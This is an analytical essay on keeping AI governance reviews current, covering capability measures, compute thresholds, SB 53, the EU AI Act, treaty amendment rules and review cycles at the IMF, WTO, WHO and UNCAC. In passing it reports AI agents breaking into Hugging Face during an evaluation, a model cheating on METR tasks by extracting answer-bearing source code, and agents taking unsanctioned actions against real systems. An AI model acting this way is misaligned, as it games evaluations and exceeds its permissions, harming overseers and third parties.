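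The UN's scientific panel has partly filled the gap. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that by the time evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on it", quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it released another report, on AI agents and the loss of human control, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes that breach as the panel's main concern. An expert body can evidently publish within a couple of months when it covers a single subject and doesn't have to rate countries.

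### Reasons to doubt the measures

METR's tasks have sometimes been too short for the models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but until then reviewers had no reliable figure for the newest models.

Cheating makes long tasks even harder to score. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

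The estimated horizon of a working week could therefore be far too high or far too low. It also doesn't measure danger, since a model with a horizon 17 times as long isn't 17 times as dangerous. A small gain can matter a great deal if it lets a model finish an attack, while a large gain may not matter at all. These objections weaken any attempt to set a review interval by formula, but they don't make old findings more current. A body that can't measure the newest models has more reason to worry about relying on old findings.

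The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is a more serious objection. Naam compares METR-style projections with records from inside AI companies. He finds that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear or impossible tasks. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 to 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

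*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. METR's new suite includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation of AI. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores can also depend heavily on how a test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with software that OpenAI had helped to tailor, and 62.7% with the neutral version, as reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

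So a reviewer shouldn't tell a government that AI can now do a week of a professional's work. But the age of a finding depends on how much AI has changed since the cut-off date, and records of real work show rapid change too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
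| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks was similar in both months, the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, less time than the FATF takes to go from a visit to a published report. The mix may have changed, because staff could hand over different work as the models improved, and OpenAI was measuring itself. Naam may also be right that progress is slower at 80% success, which matters for anyone who wants dependable automation. A lower success rate can be enough for misuse, because an attacker can often try again.

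A small experiment suggests that newer models also help people with at least one kind of work. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to speed up an AI training program. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot used a single task with an easily scored result, so it provides little evidence about work that depends on judgment.

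Slow adoption is a good argument against rushing some kinds of review. In October 2025 the Key Update found only limited effects on jobs and wages overall, despite wide use of AI. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people probably used it when the 2026 edition appeared. A body that reviews rules on AI in hiring or schools might lose little by waiting. Frontier developers' duties are different because they apply when a company trains, tests or releases a model. If a model can find serious software flaws, a few capable users are enough to cause harm, even in countries where hardly anyone uses AI.

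Experts also disagree about what comes next. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or speed up dramatically. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, but Anthropic had it redact some of the key evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration.

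This disagreement matters for a timetable meant to run into the 2030s, and it is a reason not to fix the interval on the assumption that today's pace will continue. It matters less for the delay in a single report. While a standard is frozen for 17 months, the time horizon will at least double unless its doubling time is longer than 17 months, which is about four times METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

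## Which obligations go out of date, and how they can be updated

A country does not need different laws just because AI agents can complete longer tasks. For example, a duty to report serious incidents is worth having whether a developer's agents can finish a two-hour task or a week-long one. But a list of required tests can become incomplete when a new danger emerges, such as AI self-improvement.

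For each duty, a reviewer can ask whether assessors who had known about the new capability would have asked the country for something else. If so, the finding is out of date, even if the assessors visited recently; otherwise it still holds.

### Three kinds of obligation

By this standard, findings about some obligations last much longer than findings about others. The lifetimes below are rough estimates from the laws discussed in this section, and nobody has measured them.

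| Kind of obligation | Examples | What makes a finding out of date | Rough lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and powers | A regulator; the right to demand documents or test a model | Repeal, or the loss of staff and money | Several years for powers, about a year for staffing |
| Procedures | Incident reporting, audits, publication of a safety framework | Events or working methods that the procedure doesn't reach | One to three years |
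| Numbers, definitions and test lists | A compute threshold; the definition of an incident | New training methods or new capabilities | Months |

The EU's 2024 AI Act shows that general powers can stay useful as AI changes. It lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. These powers applied from 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests, which covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The incidents happened two years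 after legislators wrote the powers, but the Commission could ask about them without any new powers.

A regulator's capacity is harder to rely on than its legal powers, so assessors could leave a finding on the Commission's powers alone for years but would need to check its staff and tools much more often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. Whether 36 is enough depends on how many models there are and how hard they are to test, and both can change within a year. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical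 way to check such figures.

An old institution can also keep all its powers and still miss a new problem. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, four in five of the bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. They mostly place duties on the firms they already supervised, such as platforms and companies that deploy AI, and rarely on model developers. An assessor who checked only that a regulator existed would miss this gap.

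Procedures stay current fairly well, but the definitions inside them go out of date sooner. Reporting deadlines, for example, don't quickly become obsolete when models improve. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to the governor's signing announcement in December 2025.

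California's definition of an incident is more fragile. It covers four cases:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

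OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Unless someone was hurt or the losses were enormous, the break-in could well fall outside all four. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. Such events are no longer rare. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

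Foreign assessors would have trouble seeing how the Californian procedure works in practice. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the state will produce only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in January 2027. A review team without confidential access would depend on a summary that could be a year old.

### How the laws update their numbers and definitions

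The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that legislators write many laws as if technology stood still, and that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at changing them. The EU's compute threshold is a good test of this account because the legislators expected it to go out of date.

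Under the AI Act, general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria.

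The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It does this by delegated act, which amends limited parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. A new threshold can therefore become law three to six months after the Commission adopts it, or sooner if both institutions say early that they won't object.

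The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025). France and Germany wanted to raise it to relieve their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

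Meanwhile the EU amended the AI Act itself through ordinary legislation in a little over eight months, whereas changing one number by the quicker method had been under discussion for a year. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted them in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that they took effect on 27 July 2026.

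Marchant's two causes therefore explain only part of the delay. The Act has a mechanism for change, and the legislature acted quickly when it wanted to, but there is no deadline for deciding whether to change the threshold. Before the July amendments, the Act's yearly review covered only the list of high-risk uses and the banned practices, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. The numbers most likely to go out of date had no fixed review of their own. The first wider evaluations were due in 2028 and 2029, with later ones every four years.

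California's Department of Technology, by contrast, cannot change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to change them, but an outdated definition stays until the legislature passes a new law. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour a simple compute threshold, even an imperfect one.

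| Law | What can change | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 10²⁵ threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | When necessary |
| EU AI Act | The status of one model | The Commission | At any time |
| California SB 53 | The definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold | The legislature, on the department's advice | Advice every year |
| California SB 53 | A large developer's safety framework | The developer | Review at least once a year |

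New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the governor's announcement, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and report every year. Its reports can provide regular evidence that a rule is out of date, but someone will still have to change the rule.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also commits signatories to look for other systemic risks. This works better than a closed list of tests because a country that relied on the Code would not need a new text each time a new danger appeared, though assessors would have to judge whether developers had searched seriously.

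In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) found few US health, safety and environmental programmes that both revise their rules in light of new knowledge and take steps to produce that knowledge. In one well-known example, the law requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, and the agency gathers research for those reviews. Even so, the agency set its first limits for fine particles in 1997 and did not revise them until 2006. A fixed date therefore doesn't guarantee a timely change, but it gives courts, critics and foreign assessors a deadline to cite when the change is late. The EU threshold can be updated but has no fixed date for review. California schedules advice on updates every year, but that advice has no power to change the rules.

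### A compute threshold that a country follows to the letter

A fixed compute threshold can become wrong in two opposite ways, one of which is by covering too many models. According to Ansari, the computation used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, and the threshold soon covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which Ansari says Erben and colleagues proposed, would offset about 20 months of growth.

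Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, which means that a fixed threshold can miss capable models. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every *e* months, then after *t* months a developer needs only

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*e*)

where *C*₀ is the amount needed at the start. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that *e* had been about eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of roughly five to 14. Suppose a standard sets the threshold at 10²⁶ because models at that level have a dangerous hacking ability. With *e* at eight months, the amount needed for the same ability would fall as follows:

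| Time since the threshold was right | Computation needed | Equivalent in the FATF's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | Youngest facts at publication |
| 17 months | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Youngest standard at publication |
| 53 months | 1 × 10²⁴ | Average age of the standard, six-year interval |

The range for *e* makes these figures uncertain. After 17 months, the amount could be from about 1 × 10²⁵ to 4.3 × 10²⁵, though every value in that range is below the threshold. The estimate also concerns general language performance, and hacking may follow a different trend.

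Besides improving the training method, a developer can make a model more capable by training it on the output of a larger one, letting it think for longer when it answers, or giving it better software for working as an agent. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which helps the threshold cover models that improve through extra training. SB 53 doesn't count the computation a model uses while it answers.

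Raising the threshold exempts models that are too ordinary to regulate, but it also exempts more of the small, capable ones. Lowering it does the reverse. No single number can correct both errors, so a country also needs a way to regulate a model because of what it can do.

The threshold is still useful if the first model with a new danger usually comes from one of the largest training runs, because it covers that model before cheaper copies arrive. California's legislature acknowledged that this coverage is limited when it wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose serious risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Whether the threshold is enough depends on the danger. A government may most want early warning from the first developer, but that warning won't stop someone from misusing a cheaper model a year later.

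Suppose assessors visit a country whose law copies the Californian definition, and the international standard requires exactly that definition. A local developer has used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that hacks as well as last year's best model. Because the developer has never trained anything larger, it complies with the law even if it doesn't report to the government before release or notify it of an incident.

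The assessors should still rate the country compliant on the threshold, because the standard requires 10²⁶ and the country applies it. Marking it down would punish the government for the standard-setters' choice, and another team might treat the next country differently. But the assessors should state the date of the standard and plainly describe the gap alongside the rating, for example: "The country applies the required threshold. On 1 March, one model below it matched the hacking results of models above it. No authority can extend the duties to that model."

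The last sentence of that finding concerns the country's own institutions. Assessors can rate those without waiting for a new standard if the existing one requires a power to update. A country with an EU-style power to designate models would have less excuse, and assessors would ask why it had not used the power. Both countries should get a lower effectiveness rating if the intended outcome is that oversight reaches the most capable models. Assessors should also report the gap to whoever writes the standard, because every other country with the same threshold has the same gap.

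### Duties that depend on a developer's own policy

Legislators can avoid many outdated numbers by making a developer write its own safety rules and then holding it to them. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, when it uses outside evaluators and what triggers an update. It must review the framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

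A law that binds a company to its own framework can stay current where a fixed list of risks would go out of date. OpenAI already had a threshold for AI self-improvement in 2025, before any of its models reached the High level. Such a law would have covered that risk without an amendment, and assessors could have asked whether OpenAI was keeping to its threshold.

The company can loosen the rules just as easily. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy was stricter in some respects, since it introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap for safety work. But if a country's law had required Anthropic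 to follow its own policy, that country would have lost the pause commitment without a vote in its legislature.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. But these duties don't let the state reject a weaker version, and they don't set a minimum for the framework's thresholds and safeguards.

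Assessors who rate only the law would find it unchanged and the developer compliant with the policy in force. They also need to compare the company's current framework with earlier versions and record which version they read. They should ask whether the regulator can refuse a change, or at least require the company to replace a safeguard it has removed. A finding on a company framework applies only to the version assessed, and a new version can take effect the day after the visit.

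A statutory minimum would limit the damage, but it would need updating too. It could last longer if it concerned procedure, for instance by requiring an outside evaluation before a company weakens a safeguard. The company could still add protections without asking anyone.

### How treaties change technical rules

An international AI standard would need its own way to stay current. If every participating country had to ratify every new test list, each list would be out of date before it took effect. Shipping regulators had this problem with the 1960 treaty on safety of life at sea. Amendments needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the treaty's parties, and those that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never got enough acceptances to take effect.

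The 1974 version reversed the rule for most technical amendments. Under tacit acceptance, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopts an amendment and sets a date for it to take effect. It takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. Parties have at least a year to object, and the amendment takes effect six months after that period ends, so the process takes at least 18 months. The IMO also groups most changes so that they start on a common date every four years, because shipowners and national authorities complained about constant revision.

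Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can use a faster procedure to "adjust" the reduction schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls. They try for consensus and can vote if that fails. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Expert panels assess the science, environmental effects and technology at least every four years. This combination of regular assessment and the power to act on it comes close to what McCray, Oye and Petersen were looking for.

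Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in October 2022. An AI treaty with the same rules could tighten an existing compute threshold quickly but might take years to add an unlisted danger. Adding new dangers matters more for frontier AI, so a treaty should let its members add subjects for testing by the fast procedure and require ratification only for new powers or duties.

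Even adjustments would leave a long delay if assessors then used the FATF's procedure. The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet once a year, and proposals must reach them six months before the meeting, so a need that arises at a random time waits 12 months on average for a decision. The change would take effect six months later, and the first report applying it would come about 17 months after that, for an average detection delay of 35 months. With the IMO's minimum period for tacit acceptance, the wait for the amendment to take effect and then for the first report would also total 35 months, not counting the time to draft and adopt the amendment.

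The FATF's Recommendations are not a treaty, so its Plenary can change them at any meeting without parliaments having to ratify the changes. An AI review body could set standards this way too and rely on trade measures or public pressure to make countries comply. Its standards would lack the legal force of a treaty, and governments that had no say in a change might resist it.

Near-universal membership makes obligations slower to update. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, and its rules have to suit countries with very different industries and administrations. Many need time or money to comply, so a common start date has to allow for the slower ones. Broad membership is worth the delay when production can move to any country outside the treaty. Frontier training currently takes place in only a few countries, so a smaller group could agree on test lists first, as Ho and colleagues suggested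 for urgent risks, while a wider treaty covered institutions and basic powers.

The standard can also include fewer requirements that go out of date. Instead of setting a fixed numerical threshold, it could require each country to have an authority that can bring any frontier model under its rules within, say, 60 days, and to show when the authority last considered doing so. Assessors could check this for years without the requirement having to change. But assessments would be less consistent, since two teams may disagree about what counts as a frontier model, and developers would find it harder to know in advance which rules apply. A dated annex with the current threshold would help with both problems, as long as the authority could still cover models the threshold misses.

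Readers get none of these gains if assessors keep using an old version of the standard. If a review body published one month after a visit but still fixed the version of the standard it used 17 months before publication, its reports would have the same gaps as one based on the August 2025 standard. The recent publication date would make those gaps harder to notice, and reviewing the country again six months later against the same text would repeat them.

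## Shortening the fixed interval

If a review body keeps its standard current, the simplest way to get newer findings is to review each country more often. Four international systems work to a calendar and, for at least some countries or subjects, plan to return sooner than the FATF's six years:

- The IMF examines its members' economic policies in Article IV consultations, which take their name from an article of its founding treaty.
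- The World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews its members' trade policies.
- Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO), countries report every year on how well they can detect and contain outbreaks. Outside experts also evaluate a country every few years if it invites them.
- Countries that have joined the UN Convention against Corruption review one another, with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) as secretariat.

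| Review | Planned interval | Interval achieved | Who does the work | Time for one report | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF consultation | 12 months, plus 3 months' grace; up to 24 months for some members | Some members more than 18 months late at the end of 2025 | IMF staff | Less than the interval | None |
| WTO review | 3, 5 or 7 years, by share of world trade | Backlog in 2017, when the intervals were 2, 4 and 6 years | The government and the WTO Secretariat, in separate reports | No reliable figure | None |
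| Health self-report | 1 year | 29 of 35 countries in the Americas reported in 2021 | The government | Less than the interval | By the government itself |
| External health evaluation | 4–5 years, on request | Only one country had begun a second by the end of 2022 | Domestic and outside experts | No reliable figure | By the experts |
| Corruption convention | 5 years for each half of the convention, 10 for the whole | About 17 years between the starts of the first and second reviews of the same half | Experts from two other countries | 6 months planned, 5.3 years on average | None |

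Only the corruption convention has both a target and a recorded figure for how long one review takes. For the two yearly exercises, the table gives an upper limit, because each report has to be finished before the next is due.

### How the IMF reports every year

The IMF's *Article IV Consultation Cycles*, a decision last amended in December 2024, sets a 12-month interval in principle and allows three more months to finish. The IMF can extend the interval to as much as 24 months if the member consents, but not if the member is important to its region or the world economy, faces particular risks, or owes the IMF more than 150% of its quota (its financial share in the institution).

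Members that borrow under most IMF programmes automatically move to a 24-month interval between consultations, presumably because staff already review the programme in between. If a programme review misses its date, the member loses the longer interval, and its next consultation falls due six months after the missed date or 15 months after the last consultation, whichever is later. An AI review body could similarly let a country keep a longer interval while it sends incident figures and regulators' reports on time, and review it earlier if it stops sending them.

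The main reason for the IMF's speed is probably its permanent staff. They meet officials and, as IMF guidance recommends, ask to meet parliamentarians, businesses, unions and civil society. They then write the report, share it with the government and take it to the Executive Board, which represents member countries. The Board's views appear alongside the staff report, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2018), a group that scrutinises the IMF and the World Bank. There is no grade to negotiate, and the Board can complete some consultations without a meeting if no director objects by a deadline.

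Suppose a permanent team of five could review one country every three months because it already knew the country and mainly had to look for changes. Ten such teams, or 50 people, could cover 40 countries a year. Covering the same number with FATF-style borrowed teams would take 200 to 240 part-time places. The three months is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that an annual AI review would need its own staff.

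A permanent staff costs money every year and reduces other governments' role in the review. IMF consultations are hardly peer reviews in the usual sense, because officials from other countries see the result only at the Board. The consultations also don't give ratings, so readers can't easily compare two countries. This would be a serious drawback for an exporter of AI chips that had to decide which countries met a standard.

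IMF teams, too, have freedom over what to cover. IMF (2022), the guidance for staff, tells them to use their own judgment and not to treat the guidance as a checklist. An AI review with this freedom could take up a new danger before anyone had revised the standard, though two teams might then examine different things.

The IMF updates its general approach to surveillance much less often than its country reports. In 2014 it moved the comprehensive review of its surveillance from every three years to every five, with a smaller interim review in between, according to its *Cancellation of The 2025 Interim Surveillance Review*. It then cancelled the 2025 interim review so that staff could concentrate on the comprehensive review. An AI body on a similar schedule could publish every year and still apply a method that predates the latest models.

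Reviews can run late even with permanent staff. The IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose consultations are more than 18 months late, so their last one was at least two and a half years ago. The list at least warns readers that the findings for these members are old.

### What the WTO and WHO give up

The WTO reviews the trade policies of the members with the four largest shares of world trade every three years, the next 16 every five and the rest every seven, according to *Monitoring Trade Policies/Measures*, a chapter by Japan's trade ministry. The government under review writes one report on its policies and the WTO Secretariat writes another. The two don't have to agree on a single text, and there is no rating.

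The founding text, reproduced in WTO (2011), set intervals of two, four and six years and allowed longer ones for the least-developed members. In July 2017 the members added a year to each interval because a backlog had built up (Edwards, *Changing the TPRM*). The new intervals began in 2019, according to KEI, a non-governmental organisation.

A small shortfall could have produced that backlog. The WTO had 164 members in 2016, or 136 economies to review if the EU and its 28 member states count as one. The old intervals required about 25 reviews a year, leaving aside the allowance for the poorest members. The WTO reviewed 23 members that year, according to its *Trade Policy Reviews* (2017). Missing the target by two a year would leave 20 reviews overdue after a decade. The new intervals lowered the requirement to about 21 a year, which the WTO could meet at its 2016 pace.

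A trade policy review describes a member's policies but doesn't decide whether they break WTO rules, which is a matter for dispute settlement. An AI review of this kind could tell other governments that a country requires developers to test their models, but not whether the tests are good enough. Trade policy reviews take less work because they don't rule on policies, not because their scope is especially narrow. METI notes that reviewers may look at any trade policy, even one that WTO agreements don't cover.

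The health self-report has a fixed template, which the IMF lacks. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR)* lists 35 indicators for 15 capacities. According to UN guidance on the data, the government picks one of five levels for each indicator and can claim a level only if the country has everything the lower levels require. Officials answer the same narrow questions every year, and no visit is required.

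Even this is too much for some countries to complete every year. Between 2010 and 2016, under an earlier questionnaire, 195 countries reported at least once, but most missed at least one year. In 2021, the WHO's regional body for the Americas counted reports from 83% of its countries (PAHO, 2021). The greater weakness is that governments score themselves. A health ministry that wants to look prepared can choose a higher level, and one that wants foreign aid may have reason to choose a lower one.

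External evaluations are meant to correct for this. Razavi, Collins and colleagues write that these are voluntary and meant to happen every four to five years, while the self-report is mandatory. The WHO published its first guide for these evaluations in February 2016, and 116 countries had completed one by the end of May 2022, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*. Countries evaluated in 2016 and 2017 should have been due for a second by then, but the first country to have one was Thailand, in 2022, according to a WHO departmental report. The Covid-19 pandemic must explain some of this delay, since it occupied the same health ministries. Evaluations also happen only when a country invites them, so a country can avoid a bad result by not inviting one.

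A yearly form on AI could work well for facts that others can check, such as whether a regulator has a particular power or how many incident reports it received. It would be much less reliable for judging whether the regulator is competent. The form would also need new questions as models changed, and each revision would make comparison with earlier years harder.

### How five-year reviews fell behind

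Dropping the rating has not made reviews under the corruption convention fast. Under the rules in UNODC (2009), reviewers may not rank countries, the process must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the full report stays confidential unless the country publishes it. Only an executive summary is public by default. The organisers split the convention across two five-year cycles, the first covering criminal law and international cooperation and the second covering prevention and the recovery of stolen assets. They expected each review to take no more than six months.

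| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 2010–2015 | 181 of 190 summaries complete by June 2026 |
| Second cycle | 2015–2020 | 131 summaries complete by June 2026 |
| One review | Six months | 5.3 years on average |
| Return to the first cycle's subjects | About 2020 | From May 2027 |

The UNCAC Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)* describes the planned cycles. The Coalition is made up of campaign groups and follows the convention. Its *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026) reports the secretariat's counts of summaries.

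The average of 5.3 years comes from the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025), which draws on the coalition's own tracker of the second cycle. Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa had the quickest reviews, at one to one and a half years, while those of Bolivia and Honduras took nine. The coalition campaigns for reform of the reviews and knows of fewer completed ones than the secretariat does, so the average is approximate. It also leaves out unfinished reviews, and will probably rise as the slowest ones finish. But even the fastest reviews took at least twice the six-month target, so the conclusion that none met it is hard to dispute.

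According to a draft decision published by UNODC, governments extended the second cycle by three years in December 2019, to June 2024. They later extended it again, to June 2026. The first extension came before the pandemic, so Covid-19 can explain only part of the delay.

The original pace was probably never realistic. A quarter of the 190 member countries, or 47 to 48, were supposed to start a review in each of the first four years of a cycle. UNODC's *Celebrating 10 Years of the UNCAC IRM* (2020) counts 237 country visits and joint meetings between 2010 and 2019, with no more than 37 in any year. A country may decline a visit, so the number of reviews could be somewhat higher, but visits have become the norm.

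The secretariat attributes the delays in the second cycle mainly to countries' late self-assessments and to slow approval of summaries and reports. It says its worsening finances have also affected the work. According to the coalition's tracker, 77 of the 102 reviews still under way in November 2025 had already had their country visit, which suggests that most of the waiting happens near the end.

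The rules help explain why. The corruption report is final only when the reviewers and the reviewed country agree on it, so a government that dislikes a passage can prolong the discussion. FATF assessors, by contrast, decide the text themselves and must finish by a plenary date. In addition, the corruption reviewers work for other governments and have little to gain from finishing quickly.

Similar reviews have had the same trouble. GI-TOC, an organisation that studies organised crime, says the review of the UN convention on organised crime, which is supposed to end in 2031, will miss all its deadlines.

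Governments postponed any discussion of follow-up until both cycles had ended because they expected the cycles to take ten years, as Dell told them in a statement on the reviews. Countries therefore went without a formal check on whether they had acted on the recommendations. The slow process has also given some governments a reason to resist publishing their full reports, which they say would give an outdated picture of their laws.

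The next phase starts in May 2027, and the governments adopted a revised schedule for it on 6 November 2026, according to UNODC. In June the secretariat had suggested allowing 13 months for each review, with more time between the stages that tend to run late. It also proposed drawing all the lots that decide who reviews whom, and when, at the start of the cycle, which would give most countries at least a year's notice. These changes should make planning easier, but the phase will again have two five-year cycles if reviews stay on schedule, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM*. The planned gap between two reviews of the same subject is therefore still about ten years.

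An AI review body that announced a two-year interval on these terms could easily end up slower than the FATF. It would do better to fix the publication date and print the government's objections next to the assessors' text, so that a dispute over a finding couldn't delay the report.

### Countries need time to change their laws

Even a body that could report on every country each year might have little new to report. Governments have to draft a bill, consult on it and get it through the legislature. One to three years is a reasonable estimate for those steps, and a regulator then needs time to hire people and write guidance. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, although its amendments took only eight months. Other review bodies allow time for such changes. The FATF gives countries three years for their Key Recommended Actions, and the Council of Europe's anti-corruption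 group, GRECO, asks for a situation report after 18 months, according to U4's *How to make the UN Convention against Corruption's Implementation Review Mechanism more effective*.

Suppose assessors find that a country has no law requiring AI incidents to be reported, and the government needs two years to pass one. With annual reviews, the assessors find a bill in the legislature the next year and report the same gap. The year after that, they find a new law that nobody has used yet. They can't begin to say whether incident reports arrive and whether the regulator acts on them until the third year. With a review every three years, they would reach the same conclusion with a third of the work.

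Extra reviews also take up the time of the staff who are supposed to carry out the reforms. U4, a research centre on corruption, interviewed a small number of officials and campaigners about the corruption reviews. It found that a country usually assigns the task to one civil servant rather than a dedicated team. That person has to complete a long questionnaire, parts of which may not apply to the country, in software that doesn't let several officials work on the same document. The review stalls when the official changes jobs or has more urgent work. The interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but they are consistent with the secretariat's complaint about late self-assessments.

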